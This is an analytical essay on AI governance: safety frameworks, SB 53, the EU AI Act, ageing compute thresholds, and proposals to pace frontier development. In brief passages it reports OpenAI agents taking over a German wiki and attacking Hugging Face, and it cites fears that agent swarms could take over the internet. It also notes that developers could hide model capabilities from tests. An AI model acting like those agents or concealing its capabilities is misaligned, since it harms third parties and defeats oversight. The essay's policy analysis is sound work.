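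Such exceptions have a reasonable purpose. A company that keeps an expensive safeguard may protect nobody if criminals can get the same help from a competitor. The threat to weaken its own safeguards in response might also deter a rival from weakening theirs, as in the two-developer game. But one reckless company could then lower the standard for everyone. If that company's safeguards scored 4 out of 10, a careful developer could drop from 9 to 5 and still be more protective. The exception is also hard to apply if each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, since it will rarely see the rival's internal tests.

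SB 53 would probably allow such a clause. It requires a company to follow its framework, and a company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in the framework is still following it. The company might not have to publish a justification, because it would be using the framework rather than modifying it. However, it would have to meet the clause's conditions. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without making the announcement it promises, it would violate its framework and therefore the Act.

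In the EU, a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker does not override Article 55 of the AI Act, and the rival's poor safeguards do not lower the state of the art. The company's best argument would be that its model adds little risk once a similar one is available. Every developer could make this argument by pointing to the others' models, and the AI Office has not publicly decided whether it accepts it.

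### How a change spreads

When an international commitment changes, domestic law can require the rules for companies to change with it. In November 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought the end of CFC production forward to 1996. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up its own schedule when the Protocol's becomes faster. The EPA therefore did not need a new vote in Congress to issue its December 1993 rule, which ended manufacturers' production allowances from January 1996, apart from exempted uses.

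That statutory link mattered because a federal appeals court held in 2006 that a later decision by the parties on exemptions for a pesticide was not itself enforceable law in the United States. If the members of an AI treaty lowered its compute threshold by vote, American developers could probably ignore the new figure unless Congress had already told a regulator to apply it.

Changes can also spread upwards from company policies to the law if the law takes its standard from what companies do. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". METR's comparison found that eight of the twelve company policies stated conditions for halting the development of a model. Anthropic's was one of the eight, but the company dropped its pause commitment two months later. If the other seven companies did the same, halting development could no longer count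 as an industry consensus, and the law would require less without being amended.

The Digital Omnibus shows that failures at a lower level can change the text of a statute. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. According to its preamble, late standards and slow national preparations prompted it, but companies could press for the same relief if they were all unprepared for a deadline. Legislators are more likely to grant relief when almost no company can comply than when only one cannot, so a minimum requirement is safer if it does not depend on what most companies have chosen to do.

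### Early promises and frequent changes

Holden Karnofsky made the main argument for frequent revision before he led Anthropic's rewrite. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues that companies should adopt imperfect safety commitments early and improve them through use, much as they release and improve software. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risks of a fairly specific set of accidents, and drug regulators can demand trials, but nobody can yet study accidents caused by AI systems that don't exist. Developing equally mature methods for AI could take decades, and the dangerous systems may already be in use by the time the evidence is clear.

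Karnofsky prefers that companies try rough commitments, notice what goes wrong and publish better versions. Stopping AI development until the methods mature seems unrealistic to him, and leaving AI unregulated until then could mean accepting a high level of risk. He accepts that the early versions will be vague and poorly justified, so he suggests that critics focus less on their rigour and more on how often companies revise them, and on whether companies list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

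Anthropic's experience supports part of this. The company tried to use its sixfold safety buffer and found that it could not measure it, which a committee might have debated for years without learning. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because customers complain about a bad product within days, while a safeguard against a rare catastrophe can be useless for years before anyone notices. The first sign of its failure may be the catastrophe itself. Incident reports and deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards provide some of the missing feedback, but only about dangers that someone thinks to look for.

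Frequent revision also makes promises less reliable. Suppose a company revises its policy three times a year, and each revision has a 10% chance of removing a particular promise. The chance that the promise survives two years is

0.9^6 ≈ 53%

In practice, a company is most likely to remove a promise when keeping it is about to hurt the company's interests, which is also when other people most need the company to keep it. Mowshowitz and Habryka objected to Anthropic's rewrite because people had relied on the old promise. Under Karnofsky's measure, such a rewrite would not count against a company, because companies get credit for revising their frameworks often, whether the revisions strengthen or weaken the frameworks.

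Companies could avoid much of the problem by separating provisional measures from firm commitments. A framework might list its tests and filters as provisional, and state that the company will keep a few other commitments for two years whatever its competitors do. The company would probably make fewer firm commitments, but people would know they could rely on them.

A regulator can make a developer's firm promises harder to withdraw. The European Commission can already bind a developer to the safeguards it offers for a model. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a similar power when it investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, that a developer builds on its own model. The developer can ask the office to reopen the case if the facts change materially, but cannot release itself from its commitments. Until the office agrees to a change, a developer that breaks a commitment can be fined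 and can face further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

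## When models change faster than the rules

A rule can also become weaker without anyone changing it, when developers replace the models it was written for. The American law professor Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 about law lagging behind technology, called this the pacing problem. He blamed it partly on the speed of technology and partly on legislatures, regulators and courts taking longer to respond.

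David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A legislature may therefore regulate the wrong thing if it acts early on frontier AI, or find dangerous models already in use if it waits for evidence.

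### Measuring the lag

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the AI Office could enforce the rules for frontier models only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In the United States, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law.

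The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Gemini 4 models released by Google in the seven weeks up to November 18, 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) dates all four after mid-October, which would make the pace faster. At four models every seven weeks, Google would release about 45 more in 18 months.

Counting releases exaggerates the lag, since one model may be only slightly better than the last. The rate of improvement is a more useful measure. METR, which evaluated Anthropic from August to October, found that the ability of the company's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineering blog Tech Trenches. At twice the earlier rate, 18 months bring as much progress as three years used to, and the full range is equivalent to about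 two to four and a half years. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, so the lag could keep growing as the models improve.

Congress can introduce a bill quickly and still be slow to vote on it. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their June discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduce it, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. By mid-September none had reached a vote of the whole House, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", Saxena reports.

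California was much quicker. SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, although his veto of the earlier bill had delayed legislation by a year. SB 53 could take effect so soon partly because the large developers had already written safety frameworks.

### How a compute threshold ages

Compute thresholds become outdated at a rate that one can estimate. If better methods divide the computing power needed for a given capability by r each year, the time until developers need only a tenth as much is

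t = log 10 ÷ log r

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 2.1 years, and its developer would no longer cross California's threshold.

The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power required halves roughly every eight months. Epoch's range for each halving is 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall would take between 17 and 47 months. The threefold figure and Epoch's estimate both predate the acceleration that METR found. METR measured what models could do, not how efficiently Anthropic trained them, but the table shows what would happen if efficiency gains had sped up by the same factor.

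| Speed-up since the older estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations do the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 25 months |
| 1.3 times | 4.2-fold | 19 months |
| 2 times | 9-fold | 13 months |
| 3 times | 27-fold | 8 months |

At the middle estimate, California's threshold would become ten times too lenient in just over a year. Any new threshold from the state's yearly review would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, and by then it would already need correcting.

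Legislators could write a falling threshold into the law, but they might choose the wrong rate. A threshold that fell threefold a year would be 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. If the training compute needed for a given capability actually fell ninefold a year, the threshold would have to be 1.4 × 10^23 by then to still cover that capability. A regulator with the power to adjust the figure, as the European Commission has, can correct such an error within months. Even an adjusted threshold would miss gains that developers make without more training, for example by giving a finished model more time to work on each problem.

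### Why nesting can slow the rules down or speed them up

Suppose an international agreement on a new danger takes three years to negotiate, a statute two years, a regulator's detailed rule one year and a change in company policy three months. If each level waits for the one above, companies change their conduct after six years and three months. They can change it in three months if existing law already requires them to deal with such dangers.

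Europe's high-risk rules show the slow version, since late technical standards helped delay the duties by up to 16 months.

The takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents shows how nesting can help. No legislator had to foresee that a model might do this. Under the EU's code, discovering such behaviour can oblige a company to reassess its framework, and the company can then start monitoring for it within weeks. In California, New York and Illinois, the statutes themselves define a critical safety incident, so if the definitions leave out a new kind of incident, three legislatures have to amend them.

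Legislators can avoid some of the wait for government standards by imposing an interim duty. The SAFE AI Act could require developers to follow their own published frameworks from the first day until those standards are ready.

### Slowing the technology

Even faster rule-making may be too slow. The June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to greet another tree. Amodei and others have since proposed limits on AI development, which would slow the technology.

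On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

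The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter therefore set no limit that a company could break. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed it, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The letter led directly to the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would track how far AI is building AI. Congressman Whitesides, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Washington is "essentially flying blind", according to his office.

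Sam Altman of OpenAI had moved toward a similar position after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face. He said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but was more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

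He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Only the first step was specific enough to check. The second would need government help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.

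On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law. The first three concern risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth and most concrete is a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The fifth, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

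The company could keep working with its older model in the meantime, so a 90-day wait would usually cost it less than 90 days. Let W be the wait and s the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If the next model would take longer than W to build with the old one, the delay is

W × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose the next model would take six months to build with the old model's help. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company needs three months if it can use the new model immediately and four and a half if it must wait 90 days. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the company needs about 18 days without the wait and more than three months with it. The rule would slow companies only a little while people still do much of the research, and far more as AI takes over that work. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

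A waiting period that applies only to "significantly" more capable models requires someone to decide which models qualify. If the law set the threshold at a 20% improvement over the previous model, a developer could introduce two models, each 10% better than the last, and gain 21% without waiting. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the one in use when the last waiting period ended. They would also have to define when training finishes, or a company could declare it finished early and continue to fine-tune the model during the waiting period.

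In a June post, Willison suggested a different rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model could not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. Willison claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a competitor could use the top model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to that competitor.

### What Anthropic did on its own

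Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. When the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable for 14 days after training. It may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a new model doubled the speed of research, the rule would delay its successor by about a week.

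Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. It is hard to decide this honestly, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches objects that the essay does not say whether anyone will check which projects used the new model. METR's staff inside the company could check if Anthropic kept a log of those projects and let them read it.

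Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei will extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with the progress by January.

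Outsiders cannot confirm the length of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. But the company had already told investors in an October securities filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts this as evidence because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. That risk, from both regulators and investors, arguably made the filing more binding than the essay.

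Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had still been releasing updates to its best models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regulate the speed of AI development. CAISI could require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

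CAISI could tighten these limits without a new vote in Congress. The weak point is measuring capabilities, because a company could improve abilities that the tests do not cover or hide what a model can do. Limits on inputs are easier to check but would become outdated, as compute thresholds do.

The 18-month delay before the growth limits begin is a larger problem. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the limits would start in September 2028. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks AI might be able to do essentially all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027, and wants limits in place within nine months at most. The bill's emergency powers would start sooner, but they are for stopping one dangerous model, not controlling the pace of the whole industry.

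Wiblin expects California to act sooner. Newsom's expert recommendations would let the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin argues that companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. A company could instead describe its research as ordinary product engineering, so inspectors would have to see what the computers were running.

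Pachocki would limit the models themselves. In November he proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). If the model gives the correct next word fragments the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For four fragments with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Under the proposal, developers would not go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

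Perplexity is easy to measure, but it mostly reflects the first stage of training. A developer could stay within the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements", which could cover such gains.

| Limit | What it measures | Who can extend or tighten it | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait | Days after training a much more capable model | A qualified agency | Many small improvements |
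| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Days after training a frontier model | Anthropic | Calling other research safety work |
| Anthropic's training delay | Weeks after a planned date | Anthropic | Choosing the dates |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities or inputs | CAISI | Improving what the tests miss |
| California's proposed cap | Computing power for AI-run research | Not yet settled | Relabelling the research |
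| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Companies that agree to them | Improving the model after initial training |

### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Trump had objected to the September proposals for nearly the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them (WLRN). He has also dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "negative forces" (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

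Testing and embedded evaluators favour rich companies, as fixed compliance costs generally do. The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for leading companies, because if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader would have to wait while competitors caught up.

Anthropic's October draft bill gives the suspicion more support. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests ahead of safety. Six weeks later Amodei took a different position, writing in passages quoted by Mowshowitz that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability.

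Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the officials. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote that Amodei had devoted pages to making AI trustworthy but had written nothing about the regulator who could switch it off. The US government did make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the agency extend a wait by only 30 days at a time, and by requiring it to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

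### China

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new American model by 45 days, a company that trains two models a year would lose 90 days a year. A six-month lead would then disappear in two years if Chinese developers kept their pace.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy or steal. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei would combine domestic limits with stricter export controls, a block on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against theft.

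That combination may protect the American lead, but it makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. China has already suggested that others could use a slowdown to hold it back, and the person proposing this one also wants to deny it chips. Some prominent Chinese scientists support strict limits, though. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

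### Calls for a ban

Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). He and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders wants a 20-year prison term for building it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

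In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. Even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 42 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

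Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible, or of how Anthropic would notice if it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the concern about authoritarian states but not the other two reasons.

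A ban would also depend on measurement. According to its summary, the Sanders and Casar proposal covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others, so the law would have to state which tasks count and who tests the models. But a ban could reduce the harm from a wrong measurement by setting its limit well below the point of danger, as Scher and colleagues' compute limit is meant to do.

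### Can anyone measure the speed?

One supporter of a slowdown, quoted in Mowshowitz's post on pacing, had "no idea" how to measure a speed limit but said that a pause raises roughly the same questions. METR's work at Anthropic shows that evaluators can estimate how fast capabilities are growing, though not precisely. If the law had barred capabilities from growing more than twice as fast as before, METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate would have been consistent with either compliance or breach. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a court could not have checked the estimate from the published report.

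A limit on capability growth would therefore need a wide margin. If danger began at three times the old rate, for example, the regulator might have to intervene once the upper end of its growth estimate reached that level, which would sometimes hold back a company whose models were improving much more slowly. A waiting period and a cap on research computing avoid much of this uncertainty, because an embedded evaluator can check both against the company's records of what its computers ran and when.
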